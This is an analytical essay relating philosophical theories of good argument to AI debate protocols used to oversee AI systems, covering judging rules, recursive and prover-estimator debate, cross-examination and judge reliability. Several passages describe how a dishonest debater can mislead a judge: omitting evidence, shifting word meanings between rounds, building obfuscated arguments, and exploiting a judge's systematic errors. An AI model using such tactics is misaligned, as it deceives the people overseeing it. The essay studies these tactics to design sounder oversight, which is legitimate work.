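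Mohammed distinguishes the internal goal of argumentation, which in her example is to test opinions critically, from external uses such as holding a government to account. In her view, external uses may make the norms of argument more specific but shouldn't modify them. If a debate is meant to hold a minister to account, for example, the speakers have to test a claim about the minister's performance. The analyst should describe the dispute so that testing the claim well also serves the political purpose.

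Mohammed's view is more moderate than Walton's. Walton holds that a negotiation has a different goal from a critical discussion, and that the goal determines the norms. Mohammed holds that the goal of arguing is critical testing in every context, and that the context determines what people need to test.

### Goodwin's objection

Walton and the pragma-dialecticians assume that arguments belong to joint activities, that each activity has the function of producing some social good, and that the norms of argument are the rules people must follow for the activity to produce it. Goodwin (2007) rejects this view in *Argument Has No Function*. She agrees that arguing is useful and that people usually argue for a purpose, but she denies that anyone has shown that the activity itself has a function, or that norms would follow if it had one.

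Goodwin asks for evidence that argument regularly produces rational agreement or any of the other goods that theorists attribute to it. In the studies she cites, argument serves other purposes. Deborah Schiffrin found that people can argue for its own sake and to maintain their relationships, and Gary Fine found that debating let bright teenagers experiment with outrageous positions. In ordinary experience, the most noticeable effect of an argument is that people get angry. Goodwin also speculates that powerful people promote argument because they have the education and confidence to win, and then let the losers blame themselves. She thinks that theorists who claim a more benign function should be able to rule this out.

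*Good Argumentation Without Resolution* (1998) describes a debate that people thought was good even though it wasn't meant to resolve a disagreement. In January 1991 the US Congress debated whether to authorise war against Iraq. Over three days, 93 of the 99 senators present and 268 of 433 representatives took part, and newspapers around the country praised the debate as serious, thorough and civil. Yet members announced their votes as they spoke, nobody claimed to be undecided, and the result was predictable. One member said he was only trying to explain how he had reached his decision. The members thought they were accounting for their votes to the people affected by them.

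The praise came from participants and commentators, so it is weak evidence that the arguments gave good reasons for their conclusions. The case is still a problem for a theory that judges all arguments by how much they help resolve disagreements. It is less of a problem for Walton, who could add accountability to his list of goals.

Goodwin thinks this flexibility creates a problem, because people need to know which type of dialogue they are in before they can tell which norms apply. Walton admits that the type is often unclear, and he describes debate in a legislature as a mixture of all six of his original types. The participants could discuss which type to adopt, but that discussion would also need a type, and so on without end.

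Theorists can answer that their models are ideals, not descriptions. Goodwin replies that an ideal also needs defending, for instance with evidence that it helps people criticise real arguments better than a skilled but untrained person would.

Even if argument did have a function, she says, individual arguers wouldn't necessarily have to serve it. On one economic theory, greedy behaviour has the function of creating wealth for everyone. Governments may then be wise to make use of greed, but nobody has a duty to be greedy. Similarly, the social good a dialogue produces doesn't by itself oblige Alice to behave in whatever way helps produce it.

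A function also doesn't determine who has the burden of proof, because too many arrangements could serve it. Every society has to raise children, but it could give the job to parents, elders or trained professionals. Similarly, if arguments have to survive objections to be useful, a society could ask the person who made the argument to defend it, or that person's allies, or a group of experts. A theorist could say that the usual arrangement is the most efficient, but Goodwin would want to see that shown.

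Goodwin's own account starts from what speakers do to get a response. Alice wants Bob to take her claim about the patch seriously, but he has no obligation to listen. So she openly takes responsibility for proving it, which gives her a burden of proof and makes it harder for him to dismiss her without a hearing. Goodwin calls this a *design* view because people design their talk to create obligations for others, and often take on obligations themselves in doing so.

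### Patterson's reply

Patterson (2011), in *Functionalism, Normativity and the Concept of Argumentation*, defends the idea that argument has a function. He grants that people argue for many reasons and with many effects, but distinguishes both from what arguing is for. A mechanic may hammer metal with a wrench because the wrench is heavy, or because he is too lazy to fetch a hammer, but wrenches are still for tightening fasteners.

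According to Patterson, the purpose of argument is *rational doxastic coordination*, or bringing people's beliefs into better alignment by exchanging reasons. He compares beliefs to maps that people draw from different positions. By arguing, people can learn why their maps differ, perhaps because a rock hides a tree from one of them, and can make the combined map more accurate. Argument can succeed without agreement if people come to understand each other's views better. Threats and shared myths can also align beliefs, but they do so whether or not the beliefs are true. Patterson thinks this explains why so many cultures have kept the practice of arguing when they had other ways to make decisions.

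Patterson derives norms from this function. If the mechanic mangles the metal, we can criticise him for using the wrong tool, and we can likewise criticise a patient who chooses between risky treatments by holding a poetry slam. In his view, the rules of argument are the practices that have helped people coordinate their beliefs in the past, so people who want that result should follow them. This derives values from facts, but Patterson regards the distinction between the two as spurious and doesn't discuss it further.

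The wrench example shows that a thing can have a function even if it is misused or has side effects. But we know what a wrench is for because somebody designed it, and nobody designed arguing. The criticism of the mechanic also seems to depend more on his own goal than on the wrench's function. He wanted to straighten the metal and chose a bad way to do it. If the wrench had worked, there would be little reason to criticize him. Goodwin's example about greed shows that a duty can fail to follow from a result even when everyone agrees that the result is good, so it doesn't depend on a general gap between facts and values.

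Rational doxastic coordination is also too broad to settle particular norms. It could support a rule that Alice must disclose all her runs, or a rule that she may leave them for Bob to find, depending on which works better. Patterson acknowledges that he has only outlined his account and hasn't yet explained how we know that argument does what he says it does.

Goodwin therefore has the stronger case that a function of argument in general cannot determine what individual arguers should do. Her objection has less force where people deliberately set up an exchange for a purpose, as they do with a trial. She accepts that designers of an institution have good reason to create the conditions in which it works well, and that explicit rules and penalties can get people to comply.

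### Different norms for debaters and judges

None of these authors discusses AI debate, so applying their views to it is an extrapolation. AI debate avoids some of the difficulties Goodwin raises because its developers decide what it is for. They also don't have to show that the debaters have a duty to serve that purpose, because they can train the debaters to serve it.

The debaters are in something like a persuasion dialogue, because each wants to win. The judge wants to find out whether an answer is correct, which is closer to inquiry. Walton's closest example is a trial, where opposed advocates argue before a neutral judge or jury. He points out that an audience gives debaters a reason to defend what they say, because someone who can't support a challenged claim looks weak and may lose by default.

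If the roles are different, their norms may be too. A debater could be free to choose favourable evidence, as long as it answers relevant challenges and doesn't misreport anything. The judge, however, would have to weigh the evidence from both sides and look for what neither had mentioned. Some norms would also come from commitments the debaters make, as in Goodwin's account. If Alice says that she has reported every run, leaving out ninety of them is misreporting.

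Debaters' freedom to omit evidence depends on their opponents being able to find it. If Bob has the full log, Alice's silence does little harm, because he can bring up the missing runs. Otherwise, the judge may go on trusting the ten runs. In consultancy there is no opponent, so the consultant should volunteer the log. Developers could also require both debaters to disclose everything at the start, or replace the contest with a cooperative protocol. As Goodwin would point out, developers can't tell from the aim of informing the judge which arrangement works best.

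Courts also vary the standard of proof with the purpose of the case. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not, but criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. An 80% probability that the patch works would meet the civil standard but not the criminal one. A debate judge can report the same probability under either standard and leave the threshold to whoever acts on it.

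Training makes it harder to keep the roles separate. A verdict that ignores Alice's omission may be correct about the patch and fair to her as a persuader, but using it as a reward could teach her to omit evidence. If the trained system later answers questions without a debate, its users will be seeking information, and no opponent will be there to tell them about the other ninety runs.

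## The case for making the standard a rule of the debate protocol

A debate protocol sets out who speaks, what each debater has to answer and how the judge decides. Theorists who design these protocols tend to start from the debaters' incentives rather than from an account of good argument. They think the judge should apply whatever rule makes honesty the winning strategy, even if that rule sometimes goes against the judge's own opinion. In Goodwin's account, arguers impose norms on themselves by taking responsibility for what they say, but AI debaters learn whatever norms the protocol rewards.

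### When an honest verdict teaches the wrong thing

The alignment researcher Abram Demski asked in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020) what a judge's instructions have to achieve. The instructions should make truthfulness the best strategy for fully trained debaters and give useful feedback earlier in training, while both debaters still argue badly. People also have to be able to follow them at both stages.

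The obvious instruction to give a judge is to side with whichever answer seems more likely to be right. Demski tests it on a judge who can't add more than two numbers and wants the sum of a long list. Suppose the list is eight receipts, for 14, 9, 23, 6, 17, 31, 8 and 12. Bob gives the correct sum, 120. Alice says 130 because she counts the sixth receipt as 41.

Early in training, neither debater is reliable, so if Bob catches Alice in a false statement, that is only weak evidence that his own total is right. An honest judge's belief should barely change, and Bob gets little reward. Better arguments also get no reward if they don't change the judge's mind. Demski thinks this is why judges in school debates score the arguments instead of voting for the side they believe. The topics in those debates are familiar, and a good speech rarely changes anyone's opinion.

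Late in training, if Alice always answers first, she can take the true answer and leave Bob to defend a false one. A judge who knows this will trust Alice from the start and treat Bob's objections as probable tricks. Even if Bob proves she made an error, the judge may think it's a slip that doesn't affect her total. Alice can then announce a total, refuse to explain it and win, so the judge no longer gives her a reason to stay honest.

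Demski considers two stricter rules. Under the first, which resembles school debate, a statement stands unless the opponent refutes it, and a refutation stands unless somebody refutes that. He rejects this because it rewards whoever gets the last word. Under the second, the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. This is close to the 2018 rule that one exposed flaw is enough to lose, and it punishes lying. But it also discourages debaters from saying more than they have to, because Bob can attack every subtotal Alice offers and the rule doesn't oblige her to offer any.

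### Christiano's recursive rule

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, answered Demski with a rule that depends on how much of the debate is left. If no time remains, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If time remains and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the speaker could have defended it in a debate one step shorter. If somebody challenges it, the debate moves to that statement, and the result of this smaller debate decides the larger one, as in OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

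This gives Alice a reason to show her working. If Bob offers subtotals and Alice neither challenges them nor offers her own, the judge assumes Bob could have defended them, and Bob wins. Alice may get away with a false subtotal for a while, but Bob will eventually learn to challenge it.

In the receipts debate, Alice has to split each disputed total into two parts, and Bob picks the part he thinks is wrong.

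| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's breakdown | Part Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight receipts come to 130 | First four 52, last four 78 | Last four |
| 2 | The last four come to 78 | Fifth and sixth 58, seventh and eighth 20 | Fifth and sixth |
| 3 | The fifth and sixth come to 58 | Fifth 17, sixth 41 | Sixth |

The judge now looks at the sixth receipt, sees 31 and rules for Bob. The judge has checked three small additions (52 + 78, 58 + 20 and 17 + 41) and read one receipt, without needing to know the true total. Each round halves the number of receipts in dispute, so a list of about a million would take only twenty rounds. If Alice had said 120 and given true subtotals, every challenge would have led to a receipt that matched her figure, so her best strategy is to give the right total.

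The example also shows why theorists like the one-flaw rule. Alice's total depends on all eight of her figures, so one wrong figure is enough to defeat her argument for it. A judge who weighed her good points against her bad ones might still think she had done well, because seven of the figures are correct.

As in the ice cube debate, a right answer can lose. If Alice says 120 but counts the first receipt as 4 and the sixth as 41, her errors cancel out. Bob can still win by leading the judge to a false figure. A theorist can accept this verdict because Alice could have avoided it by giving the true figures, which training should teach her to do.

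Christiano admits that the judge's assumption about unchallenged statements is false early in training. Even later, a lack of challenge shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from making one. He says it is "basically the open research question" how much a judge can infer when a claim survives a debate of a given length. A judge therefore can't yet apply his rule mechanically. In practice, he says, OpenAI told its judges to assume that both answers were reasonable, and the winner was usually the debater whose arguments were simple enough to support conclusively in the time available.

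Demski also worried that debaters who know when the debate will end could save indefensible claims for the last moment, and he suggested ending it at a random time. Christiano replied that when no time is left, the judge shouldn't accept "X because of Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. A debater who says "I don't know, but I suspect X" should then beat one who insists on X.

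### Other ways to keep the judge honest

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in Demski's thread, thinks the judge should report an honest opinion. The debaters could get the feedback they lack early in training from another source, for example by first learning from debates between people. Kosoy would also use yes-or-no questions and assign each debater a side, so that the judge has no reason to trust whoever speaks first. Demski agreed that this greatly reduces his concerns. But for many questions the right answer is "it depends" or "the question rests on a mistake", and debaters assigned to argue yes or no could not give either answer.

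Demski also describes a more radical idea from Scott Garrabrant, in which the two sides defend unrelated claims. One team defends claim A and criticises the other team's defence of claim B, and the judge decides which team did better. The judge no longer has to decide whether two answers really conflict. However, comparing an argument about irrigation, say, with one about the weather seems to require the kind of general measure of argument quality that a protocol rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

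Christiano thinks the conflict between honest verdicts and useful ones should disappear if debate works. The better answer will then always win, and a judge who knows this will honestly believe the winner. That seems right, but it leaves open how the judge should decide before the debaters become honest.

### What a simple judge can settle

The receipts debate is a small instance of a general result from the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can solve only fairly easy problems by itself. If one AI may offer it evidence, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. With an opponent as well, it can settle questions of the form

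$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x$ is Alice's statement, $y$ is Bob's reply, and the judge $H$ gives 1 if Alice wins. The formula means that Alice has a statement that wins against every possible reply. Each extra exchange adds another "there is a statement" and another "for every reply".

If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, perfect play lets the judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that any PSPACE question can be restated as whether the first player can force a win in a game of this kind. The debaters play the game, and the judge only has to check who won.

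In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many primes there are below $10^{100}$. Nobody could check that many numbers one by one. But the protocol can require Alice to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob can point to the half where her count is wrong. After about 332 rounds of this, they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since no real system could play perfectly on every PSPACE question. They also report a small experiment in which two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, debaters who argue in words can lie about almost anything, which these agents could not do about the pixels they revealed.

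### Ambiguity and cross-examination

A debater can also change what a word means between rounds. Suppose Alice divides the receipts into travel and meals, and counts a lunch bought on a train in both. Whichever total Bob challenges, she can say that its category includes the lunch, which makes that total correct. The debate follows only the total he challenges, so the judge never sees her make the same claim about the other one.

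The OpenAI researchers who tested debate in 2019 found this problem in arguments about physics and addressed it with *cross-examination*. When Alice divides the receipts, the system saves a copy of her. Bob can later ask the copy where the lunch belongs, and the copy has no information about which total he plans to challenge. If it answers "travel", he challenges the meals total. If several copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

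Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers relied on teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, or let the debaters go back and replay a round. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. However, its designers suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both debaters would want to keep. That would be a problem for anyone who judges a rule by how debaters play at equilibrium.

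### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the receipts debate because he knew which receipt Alice had misreported. Suppose instead that he knows only that the bank balance fell by 120. He is sure that the total of 130 is wrong, but he has to guess which half to challenge in each round. He has a one in eight chance of reaching the sixth receipt, which is the misreported one. Otherwise he ends at a correct figure and loses. With a million receipts, his chance of winning is about one in a million.

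An *obfuscated argument* exploits this weakness. It is a long argument that both debaters know is flawed, but neither can feasibly find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* credits Beth Barnes with pointing out in 2020 that such arguments could defeat the debate protocols of the time. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which lets Bob find any error.

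Alice can create an obfuscated argument on purpose. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Alice could claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and itself. If she chooses X well, Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false but doesn't know which to challenge.

The judge can't solve this just by distrusting long arguments, because an honest expert may need one too. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the obfuscated one. In one of the OpenAI physics debates, the honest side was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong but couldn't say where it went wrong. Under Christiano's rule, the judge assumes that an unchallenged statement could have survived a challenge. But in an obfuscated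 argument, a false statement can survive even when the opponent is trying to expose it.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Since 2023, theorists have looked for rules under which honesty wins even if the debaters can't compute everything. Doubly-efficient debate, introduced that year by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, works for such debaters but on a narrower class of problems. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, it can reduce the human's part to a single question, but the debaters' work still grows with the size of the whole argument. Bob can add up a list of receipts himself to find the wrong half, but the work becomes infeasible for an argument with ten levels in which every claim depends on 99 others, because the lowest level would contain about $9 \times 10^{19}$ claims.

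The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. It avoids obfuscated arguments when the problem has a *stable* decomposition, one in which small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes two limits on the protocol's guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over a set of questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Also, Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy of Alice's, but the reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way, which could make it hard to learn.

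The protocol in the 2026 paper removes both limits for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob checks how easily errors in those smaller claims could change the conclusion. If the conclusion is too fragile, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges whatever small claim is left.

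The paper's main example is an AI that defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If most don't, then no more than 49 do, and at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random, even if he knows nothing about the subject. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rule, he can instead show that her argument is too fragile.

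The measure of fragility is *fractional block sensitivity*, written $\rho$. It is about 4 in the first case, which corresponds to Bob's one-in-four chance. If a conclusion needs every one of $n$ claims to be true, $\rho$ equals $n$, since Alice can hide a single error anywhere among them. When every step has a sensitivity of at most $\rho$ and the debate has $d$ levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least

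$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, each repetition has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 repetitions would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything in an argument with 99 parts at each level would mean looking at 970,299 claims.

The paper proves that honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. If Alice's answer is right, and she can break it down robustly and answer each part correctly, Bob can't beat her. If her answer is wrong, repetition will almost certainly expose it. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgment only by asking people about individual claims. In that sense the protocol is *instance-optimal*, meaning it is about as efficient as possible for each question, not just for the hardest ones.

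This protocol builds a view about good argument into its rules. Alice loses if her only argument is that 50 papers support the assumption and 49 don't, even though that may well be true. The paper defends this as natural where every judgment is fuzzy, and it seems unwise to trust a conclusion that one misread paper would reverse. This is less natural for mathematics, where a proof with a thousand steps needs every step to be right, so it is extremely fragile by this measure even if it is flawless. The receipts debate has the same difficulty, because each total depends on both of its halves. With a million receipts, a Bob who can't add them up would need about a million attempts to find the flaw. The one-flaw rule fits arguments like these best, but a debater with limited computing power also has the most trouble finding the flaw in them.

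### How much the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they must look at. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *Debate Query Complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, from the question and transcript together, to reach the right verdict.

The debaters save the judge time by doing the judge's work. Suppose the judge would normally have to run a long calculation on the transcript. Instead, Alice writes out the result of every step, and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to locate the step and three more for its result and two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination too, although nobody questions a saved copy of Alice.

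Their main theorem shows that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for essentially all the questions that debate can settle efficiently. The questions for which this holds are exactly the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each question length. A judge can't do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of the question, the number of bits read must be at least the logarithm of the question's length. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits.

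Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits would need only around 20 queries, however hard it is. That is somewhat optimistic, because the logarithm in their bound is multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the judge's calculation. If the calculation takes a trillion steps, the bound is about 43 queries. That is still very few, but a count of bits doesn't measure human effort. A person asked whether one step of a legal argument follows from two others may have to read a good deal to understand the step. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens without it.

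A judge who reads 23 bits has no informed opinion about the original question. The verdict is reliable only because of the rules and the opponent, so this judge is almost the opposite of the judge who weighs all the evidence.

### Whether debaters can learn to play honestly

A proof that honesty wins doesn't show that training will find the honest strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* criticises earlier theory for assuming that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In its model, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to a range of possible judges. In each round they receive a new question, one of them proposes an answer, both argue, and they are told the verdict but not the correct answer. The paper counts how many wrong answers they propose.

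The usual objective for each debater is to minimise the number of debates it loses. An opponent of a perfect proposer loses every time whatever it does, so by this measure all of the opponent's strategies are equally good in the worst case, including useless ones. In the paper's example, the proposer happens to begin with a wrong answer and a weak argument. The opponent responds with something that helps the proposer, the judge accepts the answer, and the proposer never has a reason to change it. This happens a quarter of the time, and the proposer is then wrong in every round.

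The remedy is to count only the losses a debater could have avoided, which the paper calls the debater's *regret*. The number of wrong answers can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In the same example, debaters who minimise regret make at most 1.5 mistakes on average, no matter how many rounds they play.

Even so, opposition isn't always the best way to learn. In another example, opponents who minimise regret can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. For cooperating debaters that don't choose at random, the paper defines the *debate learning dimension*, which exactly equals the lowest limit on mistakes they can guarantee. These are constructed cases, and they don't show that cooperation would be better for language models. But they undermine the assumption that if honesty wins the game, making debaters compete is the best way to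 teach it.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

Every result showing that honest play wins assumes the judge is right about the last small claim. In the PSPACE theorem, the judge is a program that never makes a mistake. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, human judgment is an *oracle*, a black box that returns one answer to each question, and those answers define what is true. If people consistently make the same mistake about some kind of claim, the mistake counts as the truth in the model. A debater who wins by exploiting that mistake counts as honest in the proof, although in practice this would be judge hacking.

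A protocol rule doesn't fully replace an epistemic standard. To check that honest debaters win, designers need some independent idea of which answers are correct. The judge may no longer need to weigh the whole case, but someone still has to decide whether the small claims are true and whether they support the larger ones.

Being right most of the time isn't enough either. Suppose a smudge on the sixth receipt makes the judge read 31 as 41. The judge reads the other seven correctly, but Alice can put her error on the smudged one, and her total of 130 will survive every challenge. One smudge would be enough even with a million receipts. The result depends on how often the judge is right about the claims a dishonest debater would choose, and a test on randomly chosen claims could completely miss the judge's errors on those.

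Occasional random mistakes by the judge may also harm training more than one would expect. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives an example in which cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge is always right, but at least $1.5k$ if an average of $k$ verdicts are wrong. For harder problems, the number of mistakes can grow with $k$ times the debate learning dimension. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the share of wrong predictions can eventually fall to about the share of wrong labels. A *safety case* based on debate, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would therefore need its own evidence about how often the judge is wrong and on which claims.

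## Whether a standard can be neutral between goals and still have content

The epistemic account applies one standard to every exchange, while Walton's types of dialogue and the rules of debate protocols make the standard depend on the purpose of the exchange. The epistemic account would have a clear advantage if its standard favoured no purpose and still let a judge determine which of two arguments is better. But there is a simple reason to doubt that any standard can do both.

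### The dilemma

The standard "a good argument achieves its purpose" fits any exchange, but it can't rank arguments until someone supplies a goal, and the goal then determines the ranking. Suppose Alice has two arguments that a software patch worked. One cites a thousand clean runs, and the other praises the programmer who wrote the patch. The first is better if she wants to inform a hospital, but the second may be better if she wants to win over a manager who adores the programmer.

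The standard "a good argument has true premises that support its conclusion" is enough to rank the two arguments. But the natural reason to count truth and support, rather than brevity or charm, is that people want to know whether the patch worked, and that is a goal. Some epistemic theorists openly accept that the standard serves a goal. Lumer (2005), for example, takes the standard function of an argument to be leading its addressee to justified belief.

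So a standard seems to be either empty or tied to a particular goal. The epistemic standard is still neutral in one sense, because it ranks arguments the same way whatever the exchange is for. Weight in kilograms is neutral in this sense too. It ranks suitcases the same way for everyone, but a traveller and a weightlifter use the ranking differently. To escape the dilemma, a defender of the epistemic standard has to show that it is also neutral in a second sense, which is that people have reason to follow its ranking whatever their goal.

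### Siegel on context and purpose

Siegel (2014), in *Argumentative Norms*, discusses contextualism, the view that the criteria for a good argument vary with the context. For example, scientific arguments often have to explain something, and legal arguments have to rely on admissible evidence. Siegel asks in which context anyone could establish contextualism itself. If the argument for contextualism is good only in some contexts, people in the others have no reason to accept it. If the argument is good in every context, its quality doesn't depend on context. Contextualists therefore contradict themselves if they claim both that their view is simply better than its rivals and that no view can be.

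Siegel doesn't think that prominent contextualists make this mistake. One of them, Geoff Goddu, uses the different standards of proof in civil and criminal trials as an example, but he presents his point as true everywhere, not just in courtrooms. Siegel accepts many norms that vary with context, as long as the argument for them holds in every context.

His argument doesn't settle the dilemma, because he distinguishes contexts from purposes and grants that norms differ between purposes. I doubt the same argument would work against someone who thinks the quality of every argument depends on its purpose. That person can say without contradiction that the argument for their view is good for finding out whether the view is true, since anyone who asks whether it is true already has that purpose.

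Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, has a better reply. Whoever recommends a means to a goal needs evidence that the means works. Researchers test drugs with double-blind trials because the evidence shows that these do everything single-blind trials do and also control for the placebo effect. The trial is a means to a goal, but the evidence supports the claim about trials whether or not that support serves any goal. If that is right, every judgement about what serves a goal relies on a kind of support that doesn't vary with the goal.

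This gives developers a reason to care about good evidence when they choose a judging standard, whatever they want from debate. It doesn't show that the judge should rank arguments by how good their evidence is. An advertising agency needs good evidence about which of two slogans sells more soap, but neither slogan has to contain any evidence. Developers could likewise have excellent evidence for a rule that the judge must accept any statement the opponent doesn't challenge.

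Siegel had called the norms of the different approaches compatible, but after an objection from Lumer he accepts that they sometimes conflict. For example, pragma-dialectics lets the parties agree on their own rules for defending a claim, which an epistemic theory can't allow. Siegel still thinks that people can evaluate one argument in several ways. A critic can publish several evaluations side by side, but a judge whose verdict becomes a single reward has to combine them or choose one.

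He also grants that his account gives no criteria for assessing particular reasons. Those criteria have to come from epistemology, logic and probability theory. The standard "premises that support the conclusion" therefore has less content than it seems to, because a judge still needs to know what counts as support.

### Bermejo-Luque on correctness

Lilian Bermejo-Luque tries to define good argument without mentioning a goal. In *The Justification Of The Normative Nature Of Argumentation Theory* (2006) she objects to "instrumentalist" accounts, which treat a good argument as a means to some result, such as agreement or persuasion. A person can use a knife well and still fail to make the cut, or can make it with scissors instead. She thinks argument and justification can't be separated in this way, because anyone who argues well for a claim justifies it, and no one can justify a claim without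 arguing.

She concludes that justifying is what makes an activity arguing. This lets her agree with Goodwin that argument has no function and still hold that some arguments are better than others.

Bermejo-Luque thinks that Biro and Siegel face a dilemma of their own. They write that an argument succeeds to the extent that it makes belief rational. If "rational" means "justified", they have said only that a good argument is one that justifies. If it means "held for reasons, good or bad", the definition has content but describes something other than good argument. Someone who unknowingly relies on false premises can have a rational belief in this sense. People can also form such beliefs without good arguments, and a good argument may fail to produce one.

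She admits that "justification" alone would be nearly as empty, so she explains what it involves. To justify a claim is to show that it is correct, and a claim is correct if the speaker asserts it with no more force than the reasons allow. If the evidence in the patch debate supports 80% confidence, "the patch probably worked" is about right and "the patch certainly worked" is too strong. A judge could check this, and rewarding correct claims might teach debaters to hedge accurately.

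However, a definition of arguing doesn't establish when people should care about arguing. Someone who moves a bishop along a row isn't playing chess, but that rule doesn't help anyone choose between chess and cards. Bermejo-Luque would reply that people can give up chess, whereas giving up this standard would leave them unable to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. Developers of AI debate could then no longer ask whether a verdict was mistaken. But people can keep that distinction and still rank arguments by something else. A negotiator, for example, can know which of two arguments is sounder and use the other because it will get a settlement in time.

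### Popa on criticism without standards

Eugen Popa thinks that critics can do without fundamental standards. His main example in *Normative Argumentation Theory Without Fundamental Principles* (2016) is pragma-dialectics. Its defenders justify their rules by the problem the rules solve, which is how to resolve differences of opinion. But they count only resolutions "on the merits", by which they mean reasonable ones, and in their theory a reasonable resolution is one that follows the rules. Their justification is therefore circular, because the resolutions that are supposed to justify the rules are defined by those same rules.

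Applying a rule raises a similar problem. To apply the rule against preventing people from expressing a view, a critic needs a criterion for what counts as preventing, such as describing the other person as unworthy to take part. The critic then needs a criterion for what counts as describing someone that way, and so on. Popa argues that the critic can end this regress only by stopping at an arbitrary point or reasoning in a circle.

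He proposes that critics treat every ideal of good argument as a tradition, with none above the others, and look for anomalies inside each one. Suppose Alice is about to attack a view that Bob never expressed, and Bob tries to cut her off. If he succeeds, he breaks the pragma-dialectical rule against preventing people from speaking, but if he fails, she will break the rule against misrepresenting an opponent. The rules therefore forbid an interruption that may keep the discussion on track. A critic can point this out to pragma-dialecticians without having a rival theory.

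Popa admits that such a critic can't give people an independent reason to accept the criticism. He hopes they will accept it anyway, because an anomaly shows them how they might improve their own tradition. He also considers the objection that avoiding commitment to any ideal is itself a commitment, which he compares to accusing someone with no addictions of being addicted to having none.

Patterson (2016), in *Commentary on E. Popa's "Normative Argumentation Theory Without Fundamental Principles"*, is sympathetic. He thinks theorists came to accept images as parts of arguments in roughly this way, after about twenty years of work on cases their theories couldn't handle. But he says Popa leaves open where criticism gets its authority.

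Popa's method works well on the instructions in AI debate experiments. A reader can see, without a general theory of argument, that Kenton and colleagues' rule against unproved theorems can conflict with their instruction to consider only whether the answer is correct. The developers could remove the conflict by dropping the rule or by asking the judge about the whole proof, but the conflict is not a reason to choose one over the other.

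Popa has the same difficulty when he says that an anomaly should lead people to look for a better tradition. A tradition that can handle the anomaly is better in one respect, but it may be worse in others. Critics can accept this because they can point out a problem without resolving it, but a debate judge has to pick a winner every time.

### Blackwell's theorem

A neutral standard can rank some pairs of arguments and leave the rest to the goal, a possibility the dilemma omits. Decision theorists have worked out this kind of partial ranking in detail for sources of evidence, which they call *signals* or *experiments*.

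*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that signals can be compared by how much each helps with a particular decision, or by an ordering that holds for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell found the condition for such an ordering in the early 1950s.

The condition is that one signal is a *garbling* of another, which means that someone who sees only the second could produce the first by adding random noise, without knowing the truth. A blurred photocopy is a garbling of the original page. As *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states the theorem, any Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with signal P as with signal Q in every decision problem if and only if Q is a garbling of P.

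Adding noise to a signal never makes it more useful. The other half of the theorem is that if Q isn't a garbling of P, Q is strictly better for some decision. In many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, so which one is better depends on the decision.

### Three debate protocols

None of these works applies the theorem to AI debate, so the following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a debate protocol either flags an answer as wrong or doesn't. Protocol X flags answers readily, including 90% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Protocol Y flags only answers that seem clearly wrong, including 50% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Protocol Z flags 70% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones.

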